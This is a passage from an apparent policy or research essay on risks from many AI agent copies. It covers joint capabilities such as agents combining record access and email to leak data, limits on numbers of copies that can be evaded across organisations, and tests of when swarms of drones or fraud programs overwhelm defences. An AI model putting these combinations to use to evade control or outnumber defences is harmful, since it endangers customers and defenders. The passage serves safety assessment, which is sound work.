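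Finally, pacing limits only those who adopt it. A criminal with an open model can start as many copies as the available hardware allows, and has no reason to report the results. Developers' tests would still help, because they could show defenders how much a larger group of copies is likely to gain and whether faster removal would contain it.

### Joint capability

A joint capability is something a group can do that none of its members can do alone. The threshold model covers one kind. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, lists "collective capabilities that no individual agent possesses" among the risks. These include more than threshold effects, because even a small group can gain an ability its members lack. For example, if one agent can read customers' records and another can send email,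 the two together can leak the records.

A safety assessment based on joint capability would therefore cover the agents' permissions as well as their number. A tester would list what the agents can do between them, identify the dangerous combinations, and then test whether adding copies makes any of those combinations more likely to succeed. This would avoid running large tests on groups that lack access they would need to cause harm.

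Whether anyone can carry out such an assessment also depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents governed by one organisation, agents from several organisations that operate under agreed rules, and agents on the open internet with no common authority. An organisation that runs every copy can count them, limit them and switch them off. When agents from several organisations meet on a shared platform, each organisation may have tested its own group and stayed below its own limit, but the combined group may be larger than any of them tested or allowed. On the open internet, perhaps nobody knows how many agents are in contact. Crawley and Tanaka address their proposals mainly to the leading laboratories, so the proposals best fit the case of a single organisation.

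### Tests for narrow systems

Most of this work concerns agents built on language models. Reid and colleagues write only that their framework may extend to narrower systems. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) studies how population size affects simulated agents that reproduce and mutate. Those agents are not copies of one system, because mutation makes them differ.

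The variable b measures collaboration, and a narrow program that cannot communicate cannot collaborate. Nor can a program make more copies of itself if it cannot obtain computing resources. The threshold in Crawley and Tanaka's model is therefore unlikely to apply to the fraud program or to a simple attack drone. The owners of these systems could still run enough copies to overwhelm a defence, as in the earlier example of a city that can engage only 100 drones at once.

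Testers can often find that kind of threshold without assembling the whole group. They can measure how often a single drone gets past the guns and how many drones the guns can engage, then calculate what would happen with 400. For the fraud program, they would need its success rate per message and the number of cases the banks' investigators can handle in a day. They should also run several copies on the same cases to find out how often they succeed together.
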